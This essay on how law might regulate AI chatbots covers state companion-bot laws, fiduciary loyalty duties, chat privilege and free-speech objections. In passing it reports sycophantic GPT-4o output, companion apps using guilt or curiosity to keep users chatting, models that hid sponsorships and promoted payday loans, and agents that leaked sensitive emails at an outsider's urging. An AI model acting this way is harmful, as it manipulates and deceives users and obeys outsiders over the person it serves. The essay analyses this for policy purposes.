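Providers could train models on adults' chats with consent, but clicking "accept" on general terms would not count as consent, and refusing could not take more steps than agreeing. Providers could not sell chat logs. They also could not infer a user's emotional weaknesses, except as far as her request required or to keep her safe. The bill also forbids any suggestion that a conversation is confidential, so Meta AI could no longer tell people that their secrets were safe. A user could sue for $5,000 for each breach of the data rules without showing any loss.

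The protection against harmful design is narrower, and it shrank between drafts. The January draft by Winters and colleagues would have required providers to mitigate risks to users of any age, as the state attorney general's rules prescribed. The June draft would require providers to measure the risks of emotional dependence and compulsive use for all users and publish the results every quarter. But it would require them to switch off a dangerous feature only for users they knew, or should have known, were minors.

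New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 follows the model. According to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, it would hold businesses that develop or distribute chatbots liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill covers customer-service and productivity tools as well as companions. Providers could generally keep chat logs for two years, compared with five in the model, and would face civil penalties of $5,000 per violation.

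Three members introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, has higher penalties of $20,000 but gives companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts. That defence makes it much closer to a duty of care.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) contains nearly the same liability clause, but the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee in March. EPIC also supports a federal People-First Chatbot Act, which the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individual users could enforce.

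### What twelve states require

The laws that states have passed are more modest. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve enacted by the start of September. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

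| Requirement | Which of the twelve laws | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All | Everyone |
| Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | All | Everyone |
| Follow an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | Users in crisis |
| Limit such things as sexual content and manipulation | All except New York and Rhode Island | Minors |
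| Make an effort to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia | Minors |

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that simulates human conversation. Most states ask companies to take reasonable measures against harmful output, but Connecticut has an unusually strict rule for minors. A company may not offer them a companion chatbot if it can foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

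California then went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation requiring child-risk assessments and independent audits, the central duties of Senator Padilla's SB 1119, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). These requirements are closer to a duty of care than to a list of bans.

### Washington's eight techniques and New York's twelve features

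The version of Washington's law that the state House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. The bill names eight of these techniques, including prompting a child to come back for emotional support, imitating a romance, encouraging secrets from parents, simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection statute.

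The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest how a designer might get around this list. The ban on simulated distress would cover the neediest reply they tested, but not the far more effective curiosity hook, which expresses no distress and does not obviously fit any of the other seven descriptions. A state lawyer could argue that the list begins with "including", so other ways of prolonging an emotional relationship also count. That may well be right, but a court deciding what else is manipulative would be applying a standard, which brings back the uncertainty that the list was supposed to remove.

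Washington's wording also leaves out some unintended effects. It covers excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI designed the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to do either.

New York closed that gap with the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. One of the twelve features it bans for minors is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy", whatever the company intended. Others include emotional appeals, unprompted questions about a user's feelings, and any claim to a personal or professional relationship with the user. The definition of a covered system is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT, and the attorney general can add more features that simulate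 companionship or deceive minors.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and make a company hand over its profits from the violation, much as a court would with a disloyal trustee. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

New York's list has the opposite fault to Washington's. It covers conduct that should not be banned. The law doesn't define flattery, so a company has to guess how warmly its chatbot may praise a good essay. A 15-year-old who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better may be asking for a "personal opinion", which is also on the list. The memory rule is more worrying, because it bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. On its face, if a girl said yesterday that she wanted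 to die and seems low today, the chatbot could not take yesterday's statement into account.

The text makes no exception for companies that take reasonable measures either. A language model produces its answers partly by chance, so no company can guarantee that its model will never flatter a child. In practice, much will depend on which cases the attorney general chooses to bring.

### When a rule is better than a standard

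The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. A legislature should therefore write a rule when the same conduct occurs very often, because it only has to decide once what the law requires, and thousands of people can then follow the rule. Telling users that they are talking to software is a good subject for a rule. So is the use of chat logs for advertising, since a regulator can check a company's systems for it. Manipulation is a poor subject because its form changes with each model, and the same sentence may be kind in one conversation and coercive in another.

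Governors have vetoed AI bills they considered too broad. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill to keep chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. According to the Associated Press's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*, he thought it might amount to a total ban on minors' use. In November 2026, less than a month after signing the ban on twelve features, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to warn users about inaccuracy. She raised constitutional doubts and objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", as quoted in Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

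Rules that cover only minors are easier to pass but leave adults with little protection. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant quoted by Giella, expects companies to build to the strictest state's standard rather than run fifty versions of a chatbot. If so, adults would benefit from rules written for children. But once a company has to check ages, running separate versions for children and adults becomes fairly cheap, and New York's law effectively encourages this by allowing the banned features for anyone whom an approved check has identified as an adult.

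### Google and the state bills

Rules on named features also give companies something specific to lobby against. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law but were more favorable to industry. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules. The bills also limited who could sue and used careful wording to narrow the cases in which a company had to treat a user as a minor.

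Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about the company's role. An executive at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The shared wording strongly suggests some coordination, but it doesn't establish who wrote the bills. The trade group also argued, reasonably, that a company can't be sure a user is a minor without collecting more information about everyone.

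Four of the six bills had become law by August, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), although legislators may have removed some of the exemptions before the bills passed. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed Arizona's bill on 19 June. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she objected that it stopped families from suing, limited damages and restricted the state's own ability to bring cases.

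The Arizona bill's penalties support her argument. They were $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 per company, so a company would reach the cap after 500 violations. At New York's top rate, 20 violations would reach the same sum. The Arizona bill also barred the attorney general from adopting any rule that went beyond its express requirements, so the state could not have added new manipulative techniques to the list.

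The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, says that large technology companies "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in state after state. It contrasts those bills with New York's, which the sponsors developed with the attorney general and the legislature passed unanimously.

### Manipulation law that covers adults

The European Union's ban is much more general than Washington's and protects adults as well. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35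 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, the first ban covers techniques that have a manipulative effect even if nobody intended one. The guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback, and they also count financial harm. But they exclude ordinary persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy, and the requirement of significant harm rules out most everyday cases, such as a hook that keeps someone chatting for another 98 seconds.

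In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any consumer business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on the user's age or requires a law specific to chatbots. Axios reports that the agency has demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers.

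The Federal Trade Commission has already handled a case similar to the loan case. In 2020 it accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of calling its rankings objective while selling the top places to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The agency did not need to show that the website owed its readers loyalty or that any particular reader had chosen a worse loan. But consumers cannot sue under the federal statute, so its enforcement depends heavily on which cases the agency's leaders decide to pursue.

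### An adult who asks about a loan

The twelve state laws would do almost nothing for the woman in the loan case. If they covered her assistant, it would have to tell her it was an AI and offer help if she mentioned suicide. New York's new ban on flattery would protect her only by accident, and only until the provider checked her age.

In Utah, if a mental health chatbot recommends a product in conversation, the company must identify the advertisement and disclose any agreement to promote the product. This rule would fit her case quite well, but it covers only mental health chatbots, and hers is a general assistant.

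The Federal Trade Commission could treat the hidden fee as deceptive, especially if the provider had called its assistant impartial. European regulators would find it harder to act. The European Commission gives targeting people in financial distress with predatory loans as an example of exploiting a vulnerability. A ruinous loan might therefore qualify, but one that cost her an extra $86 probably would not.

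The People-First bill would help her most, and her best claim would come from its rule on chat logs. The bill defines an advertisement as promotion displayed in exchange for payment, which could well include a recommendation that earns a referral fee. If so, the provider broke the law when it used what she had said about her debts to choose a lender for her. The provider would answer that the lender pays for completed loans, not for displaying a recommendation, and a careful legislator would close that gap. The bill's strict liability would not help her, because product liability law has traditionally left purely financial losses to other areas of law.

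The bill would still allow the daily-use target. Its definition of compulsive use includes lost sleep, and the provider would have to assess that risk and publish the results. But because she is an adult, the provider could leave on the features that keep her awake.

If she won on the chat logs, she would receive at least $5,000, even if the recommended loan was the best available. If all 100,000 borrowers in the earlier example did the same, the provider would owe at least $500 million for a practice that earned it $20 million and cost the borrowers $8.6 million. Such liability would probably end secret referral fees. The rule would also apply to clearly labelled advertisements chosen based on the conversation, including those that help pay for a free assistant.

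## The case that fiduciary duties cannot hold against the business model

A duty of loyalty would require companies to give up income that their investors want. The legal scholars Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen think the investors would usually win. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agree with Balkin that the dominant online platforms cause harm and need regulation, but doubt that fiduciary law can provide it. In *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen called Balkin's theory "flawed—likely beyond repair".

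### What directors owe shareholders

Khan and Pozen's main example was Facebook, which, like most large American companies, was subject to Delaware corporate law. That law requires directors to pursue value for shareholders. If Facebook also owed loyalty to its users, it would have to make the site less addictive, play down sensational posts and protect privacy better, and each change would threaten profits.

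Khan and Pozen considered four ways to reconcile directors' duty to shareholders with a duty to users. Directors could put users first, but Delaware law would not allow it. They could serve shareholders by earning users' trust, but if that were profitable, Facebook would presumably be doing it already. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, but Balkin had not proposed that. Or the duty to users could yield whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, but then, Khan and Pozen wrote, "it is unclear what work the concept is supposed to be doing".

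Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that there is no conflict. Balkin's duty would bind the company, while Delaware's binds its directors, so no one would owe both duties. More importantly, directors may pursue profit only within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to ensure that it was. As Tuch explains, a director who intentionally lets the company break its legal obligations is personally liable, even if the breach made money.

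Something like this happened at Facebook. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. Facebook shareholders, including a pension fund, complained that the company had failed its users and demanded to see its internal records. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Facebook* allowed an inspection, noting that a settlement with the federal government had already put the company under a "positive obligation" to protect users' private data.

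Without such an obligation, Delaware law gives users little protection. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery that Meta's directors should have considered the harm its products did to the wider economy, since most investors also own shares in other companies. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the judge held that directors owe their duties to their own company and its shareholders.

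Directors may still choose to treat users well, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision. Tuch found only one case outside takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value. In that case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends while cutting the price of cars, and testified that the company existed "to do as much good as we can". The court would probably not have faulted a director who was less open about his motives.

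Tuch is more convincing about what the law says, but Khan and Pozen may still be right about what directors would do. In an interview with Fitch, Pozen said that shareholders' interests will continue to prevail unless a reform leaves directors "no legal choice on a business matter". A ban on referral fees does that, but a duty to serve users' "best interests" leaves directors a lot of discretion. A director can sincerely believe that longer conversations are good for people, and a vaguer duty makes it harder to show that anyone knowingly broke it.

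*Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that Delaware law may already require directors to look after personal data because their businesses cannot operate without it. Such a duty would protect users only as far as doing so protected the company.

### Profits that depend on disloyalty

Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to people whose weaknesses it profits from, even if its directors can lawfully put users first. In a summary for an online *Symposium* on their article, they point out that Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. They call an incentive this strong an "insuperable obstacle to a fiduciary relationship".

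Tuch answers that fiduciary duties exist because of temptation. The law bars trustees from pocketing commissions because some would want to. If a duty of loyalty would force Facebook to change how it makes money, Khan and Pozen ought to welcome it, because they want Facebook to change.

How much companies would have to change depends on whose version of the duty a legislature adopts. Jonathan Zittrain, the law professor who developed the proposal with Balkin, wrote in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) that dog owners would still get advertisements for dog food, but promotions for payday loans would have to stop. In 2019 Khan and Pozen wrote that Balkin had explicitly ruled out dismantling advertising based on users' behaviour. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin argued that the duty was compatible with directors' obligations to shareholders but would still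 transform digital companies' business models.

Companies could comply with Zittrain's version fairly easily, but it is much less strict than the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, because it seems to forbid only bad products, not secret commissions on good ones. Khan and Pozen call such a duty "watered-down". A duty as strict as a trustee's would avoid that criticism but would also rule out much of what these companies sell.

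Finance shows that loyalty to customers and duties to shareholders can coexist in some form. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for customers at the end of 2020, both have shareholders and often act as fiduciaries for their clients. Tuch has found no court or regulator that thinks such firms' duties to clients must yield to their duties to shareholders. But American investment advisers can deal with many conflicts of interest by disclosing them and getting the client's consent. Tuch's earlier work on financial conglomerates includes a chapter called "The Weakening of Fiduciary Law".

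Investors face more restrictions in medicine and law. A doctor employed by a listed hospital company still owes loyalty to her patients, but many American states restrict companies from practising medicine, and nearly all stop outside investors from owning law firms. These rules exist largely because legislators and professional bodies feared that owners would pressure the professionals. They lend some support to Khan and Pozen, since they limit who may own the business instead of assuming that professionals will stay loyal under any owner.

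### Is Facebook anything like a doctor?

Unlike a doctor, who applies expertise to one patient's problem, Facebook provides access to a network. It could connect people without tracking them across the internet, whereas doctors need intimate information to do their job. Patients also broadly understand their arrangement with doctors, but surveys that Khan and Pozen cite found that more than two thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests.

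Balkin answers that his comparison was always narrower than this. Tuch quotes him as writing, "I do not claim that Facebook or Uber is managing my estate". Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, quotes his definition of an information fiduciary as someone with special duties regarding information obtained in the course of a relationship. A company can owe a person confidentiality without being her doctor. This argument works well for confidentiality but less well for loyalty, because a duty about information gives little guidance on whether a site should be less addictive.

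### The risk of settling for a label

Khan and Pozen's last worry is political. In 2016 Balkin and Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries in exchange for a federal statute that would override many state privacy laws. Pozen told Fitch that this was a bad deal for the public because states had done much of the useful enforcement. He added that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should worry anyone who wants to keep the option of breaking up Facebook.

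They would rather treat platforms like public utilities and the platforms' accumulated data like pollution. That could mean taxing data collection, making companies liable for data "spills", banning certain ways of earning revenue, or limiting which lines of business a company may enter. In other work, Khan has considered splitting platforms from the businesses that compete on them, as Congress separated commercial from investment banks in the 1930s.

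A fiduciary statute need not override state law or replace antitrust enforcement, so this objection applies to one bargain more than to the duty itself. Feld's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, from the LPE Project, proposes using Balkin's idea as a framework for writing privacy laws rather than relying on courts to enforce it as a separate duty.

Specific rules for chatbots have so far passed while proposed duties of loyalty have stalled, so nobody has had to give up a stronger rule to get a fiduciary one. That trade would become a danger again if Congress offered to override laws like New York's in exchange for companies accepting a loosely worded duty.

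### From social networks to chatbots

The comparison with doctors and lawyers is much closer for conversational AI. The assistant in the loan case gave the woman an individual answer to a question about her own life, and it needed to know about her debts to answer sensibly. AI companions need even more information, including personal preferences, behavioural information and sometimes images, as Browning notes.

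But needing information during a conversation does not justify keeping it for years or using it to sell advertisements. And the woman doesn't know about the referral fee, so she understands her provider's business no better than Facebook's users understood Facebook's.

The objection about shareholders also carries over, although OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, so the law explicitly permits them to sacrifice some profit for users. But users cannot rely on that balance, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

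### Subscriptions, advertisements and referral fees

Whether a provider profits from disloyalty depends a good deal on who pays it. Balkin would apply the fiduciary model even to companies whose users pay. The comparison below suggests why such a company may still profit from disloyalty.

| Conflict | Subscription only | Advertising only | Referral fees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a business that pays the provider | Removed | Remains | Remains, and is strongest |
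| Prolonging conversations | Reduced | Remains | Largely removed |
| Using confidences to sell things | Reduced | Remains | Remains |
| Encouraging dependence so that users come back | Remains | Remains | Reduced |
| Giving worse answers to save on computing | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A subscription reduces the pressure to prolong conversations but doesn't remove it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an hour of chat costs the provider 30 cents in computing. If advertisements bring in 50 cents an hour, the provider earns 20 cents from every extra hour. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the provider $17 if she chats for 10 hours and only $8 if she chats for 40, so in any one month the provider would prefer her to talk less. But if the light user cancels after five months and the heavy user stays for twelve, the provider makes $85 from the first and $96 from the second, so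 it still has a reason to encourage the habit.

Replika sells subscriptions, yet De Freitas and colleagues found that it was among the companion apps that delayed users who said goodbye. Subscribers may also be happy to keep paying for flattery, so charging them does not by itself correct sycophancy.

Referral fees produce almost the opposite pattern. A provider that earns $200 when a user takes out a loan gains nothing from prolonging the conversation, but it has a financial interest in her borrowing. No design choice can remove that interest while the provider keeps the fee. The provider in the loan case also has a daily-use target, so it has a stake both in what the assistant recommends and in how often the user comes back.

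Advertising falls between the two. A provider that places a labelled advertisement beside an answer has less financial interest in what the answer says, but it still profits from more conversation and from knowing what users want. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues against advertising inside companion chatbots in particular, because people expect intimacy and trust in those conversations. An advertisement for dog food may be harmless in itself, but it is out of place when the companion has spent an hour consoling a user whose dog has died.

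Many companies combine subscriptions and advertising, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Subscribers on the more expensive plans don't see advertisements, but if the company trained one model for everyone and judged it by how much free users talked to it, subscribers would also get a model shaped by the pressure to keep people talking.

A provider could easily make its model favour a sponsor. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models. When system prompts told the models to promote sponsors, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, concealed the sponsorship and even promoted payday loans. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* describes the same pattern, with models recommending sponsored products at double the price of identical alternatives. Wu and colleagues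 wrote the commercial instructions themselves, so their test shows that a provider could do this without retraining the model, not that any provider does.

### Who is whose agent?

Cheong and colleagues object to fiduciary duties because agency law assumes a single agent acting under one person's control, a reason that has little to do with profit. With an AI system, one company may train the model, another may run it on its servers, a third may build the application, and others may supply tools such as a search engine or a loan comparison service. These companies and the user, through her instructions, all shape what the system does, but she has no contract with most of the companies and cannot see what they contribute.

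Outsiders can shape a model's behavior too, because it reads everything as text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's. In one test that Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details after someone other than their owner called the request urgent. The agents had nothing to gain from the disclosure, unlike a human agent who might have taken a bribe.

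Much of this argument is about whether the software could be a fiduciary, but the main proposals place the duty on companies. Cheong and colleagues also warn that an AI system with undivided loyalty to its user might ignore safety rules to help the user commit a crime. Human fiduciaries have never owed that kind of loyalty, and a lawyer who helps a client commit fraud can't use loyalty to the client as a defense.

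Employers' liability may also fit better than Cheong and colleagues suggest. Employers are liable for wrongs their workers commit within the scope of the job, and courts decide that scope partly by asking whether the worker was pursuing personal ends. Cheong and colleagues object that software has no personal ends, but a court could take that as a reason to treat everything the software does as part of the company's business.

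A more serious problem is that several companies may share control. Suppose the application maker signed the deal with the lender, a comparison service ranked loans by commission, and the model's trainer had rewarded enthusiastic recommendations. The woman sees one bad answer and cannot tell which company caused it. Under Lange's principle that duties follow control, the application maker would be responsible for the fee and the trainer for the enthusiasm. The comparison service would owe her a duty only if it had also made an undertaking to her.

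This allocation is fair in principle, but she would still have to find out who did what. It also gives companies a reason to divide the work so that nobody controls enough to be responsible. Cheong and colleagues are closer to Lange than their title implies. To address these problems, they point to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as a model for a statute that assigns different duties to different firms. They would also consider shifting the burden of proof to companies that hold the evidence, and they want AI systems to record which company shaped which behaviour.

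### Should a court be able to read the chats?

American courts generally cannot make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence while seeking legal advice. This protection is called an evidentiary privilege, and psychotherapists' patients have a similar one. Erickson writes that information given to a fiduciary is privileged, which might suggest that users of a fiduciary chatbot should have a privilege too.

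In *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest*, Robbins argues that conversations with chatbots should not be privileged. Recognised privileges protect a trusting human relationship in which the listener has an enforceable duty to keep secrets and the speaker is seeking a particular kind of help. The public benefit must also outweigh the loss of evidence. Chatbot providers owe no professional duty of secrecy and can rewrite their terms of service. A chat may also move from a tax question to a divorce to a recipe, so judges would have to decide which parts were privileged.

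Robbins warns that, in practice, a privilege would mainly shield companies. Regulators might lose access to evidence of how a system behaves, and litigants could pass awkward documents through a chatbot to hide them. The families now suing OpenAI rely on transcripts. A legislature could partly address this concern by letting users hold and waive the privilege, as a lawyer's clients normally can, but that would not solve the problem for regulators investigating thousands of conversations.

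If Congress made providers fiduciaries, it would remove only one of Robbins's arguments. Fiduciary status has never been enough to create a privilege. Financial advisers, for example, can owe their clients a duty of loyalty and still have to testify about them.

Erickson proposes that a provider should not share, sell or exploit what users tell it in ways that harm them. Robbins would support legislation to achieve much of this, with short retention periods, consent before training on sensitive chats, independent audits, and penalties for companies that misleadingly call a chatbot "confidential". So they agree about most of what a provider may do with a user's secrets, and mainly disagree about what a court may demand.

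For now, users should assume that a court can see their chats. O'Melveny's *AI Ruling Prompts Warnings From US Lawyers* (2026) reports that after an American ruling in 2026, some lawyers began warning clients not to confide in chatbots when their freedom or legal liability was at stake. O'Melveny and other firms think closed systems built for companies may offer stronger protection, but that is largely untested.

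### What the critics would do about the loan

Khan and Pozen would probably ban the fee outright. If no assistant could earn money from a financial product it recommends, a judge would not have to decide what loyalty to the woman required, and on Tuch's account the provider's directors would have to obey the rule whatever it cost shareholders. The daily-use target is harder to ban, because a company can hardly avoid noticing how many people use its product. Changing how companies earn revenue, which Khan and Pozen prefer, would help only partly, because even a company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason to keep her subscribed.

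Cheong and colleagues would ask why the model recommended the lender. If the application maker's instructions to the model included the fee arrangement, a stored copy of those instructions would settle the question quickly. If no company had kept a record, a court could presume that the fee had influenced the recommendation and require the companies to prove otherwise.

Robbins's position could hurt or help her. If she stopped paying and the lender sued, the lender could ask for the conversations in which she described her debts, although a judge could limit what it saw. If she sued the provider, she would need the same conversations to prove what its assistant told her.

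## The case from free speech and adult choice

While Khan and Pozen doubt that a duty of loyalty would restrain companies enough, civil libertarians worry that special duties for chatbots would overly restrict conversation. They think an adult may consult anyone or anything she likes, including a chatbot that flatters her or acts as her boyfriend, and that a law about how a chatbot may talk is a law about speech. They would mostly rely on laws that already apply to everyone, such as fraud law.

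### The freedom to consult a flatterer

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, responds in *The case for treating adults as adults when it comes to AI* to lawsuits over adults who talked at length with ChatGPT and reported delusions and emotional trauma. FIRE argues that if these suits succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and will in effect treat every adult "as if they are on suicide watch". FIRE accepts that words can harm adults. But it thinks adulthood includes the freedom to make mistakes, and notes that judges have traditionally not made speakers pay when their words do psychological harm to a willing audience.

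In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court threw out the case.

Unlike a record, though, which plays the same words to everyone, a chatbot answers one person, and courts have been less forgiving of words aimed at an individual. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a young woman's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to go through with his suicide. The case shows that a defendant can be liable for words alone, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot's provider owes, because she knew what she was doing and a language model has no such knowledge.

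John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if people may do something at their own risk, they must also be free to discuss it and take advice about it. He was unsure whether this held when the adviser "derives a personal benefit from his advice". He was thinking of people who make a living by promoting vices such as gambling, so his doubt does not extend to all paid advice. But taking a secret fee for sending people in debt to a lender is fairly close to what he had in mind, so even a committed liberal could treat the fee differently from flattery.

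### What liability would do to conversations about suicide

Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* argues on more practical grounds that a provider liable for failing to prevent a suicide would have only bad options. Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell another person, because they fear judgment or a visit from the police. Ending the conversation may make the user feel beyond help, offering only a hotline number can seem dismissive, and calling the police would destroy the trust that led the user to speak.

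The company behind the companion app Nomi prefers its chatbots to stay in character during a crisis while still referring users to help. Its chief executive thinks people accept help more readily from a voice they trust. According to Techdirt, laws like California's now require chatbots to break character, so companies like Nomi may have to drop this approach or leave the market.

In the comments, a reader trained in first aid asks how a company could be liable for declining to give advice and referring someone to a doctor. The article's author concedes that the company would probably win. But a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can force a company to settle, especially a small one that cannot afford to keep litigating.

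A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a conversation about suicidal thoughts earns a provider 10 cents, and one in 100,000 such conversations leads to a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend, even if the provider wins. The expected legal cost is $10 per conversation, a hundred times the revenue. If refusing to talk led to a tenth as many lawsuits, it would save the provider about $9 per conversation, even if the conversations did far more good than harm.

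This is a good argument against strict liability and a weaker one against a duty of care. A court applying a duty of care could find that abruptly abandoning a suicidal user was itself careless, and a legislature could protect providers that follow a recognised protocol. The argument has almost no force against rules on money and data, since a ban on secret commissions, for example, doesn't stop a provider from helping someone in a crisis.

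### What the judge in *Garcia* declined to decide

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims. According to Eric Goldman's blog, this defence relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than the company's own right to publish them.

In May 2025 Judge Conway accepted part of this argument. She let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer. But those rights mattered only if the chatbot's output was speech, and at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

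The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that it had not explained what made the two alike. Games communicate ideas, and the company needed to show that its model's output was expressive too. She borrowed a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful and remove them.

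Conway left open the possibility that she would later treat the output as speech. Free-speech advocates were still alarmed. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory", and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the ruling "misses the mark". Conway declined to send the question to an appeals court, and the case settled before any higher court could answer it.

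### The provider's speech, the user's right to hear it and the design

This debate often conflates three claims. One is that a chatbot's output is the provider's own speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive decisions whenever they train and fine-tune a model. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that filed a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a developer who tells raters to reward answers that reflect the scientific consensus on climate change. EFF warns that if such output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

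TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, answers that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. This argument seems wrong for the climate example, in which people chose the message. It is more persuasive for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI said it had not meant the model to flatter people, and the flattery expressed nobody's opinion.

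The claim also weakens providers' defense under fiduciary law. If a company argues that the First Amendment protects "I only want what's best for you" as its own speech, it will find it harder to deny that it made a promise.

Some also argue that users have a right to hear AI output, whoever the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not have to decide whether foreign governments had any. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely partly on listeners' rights in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Telehealth deserves broader First Amendment protections, new law review article says* makes a similar case for patients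 who consult doctors by video.

This is the best of the three claims, because a user's interest in an answer does not depend on whether a machine has intentions. But it does not give the provider a right to deceive users. The Supreme Court began protecting commercial advertising in the 1970s largely because consumers needed the information, and it denies protection to misleading advertisements for the same reason. A user's right to hear about a loan therefore does little to justify hiding who paid for the recommendation.

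The remaining claim is that design choices are expression. *Moody* partly supports it, because the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. A companion's personality is at least as expressive as a selection of posts, but a missing age check or a button that makes the exit harder to find is not.

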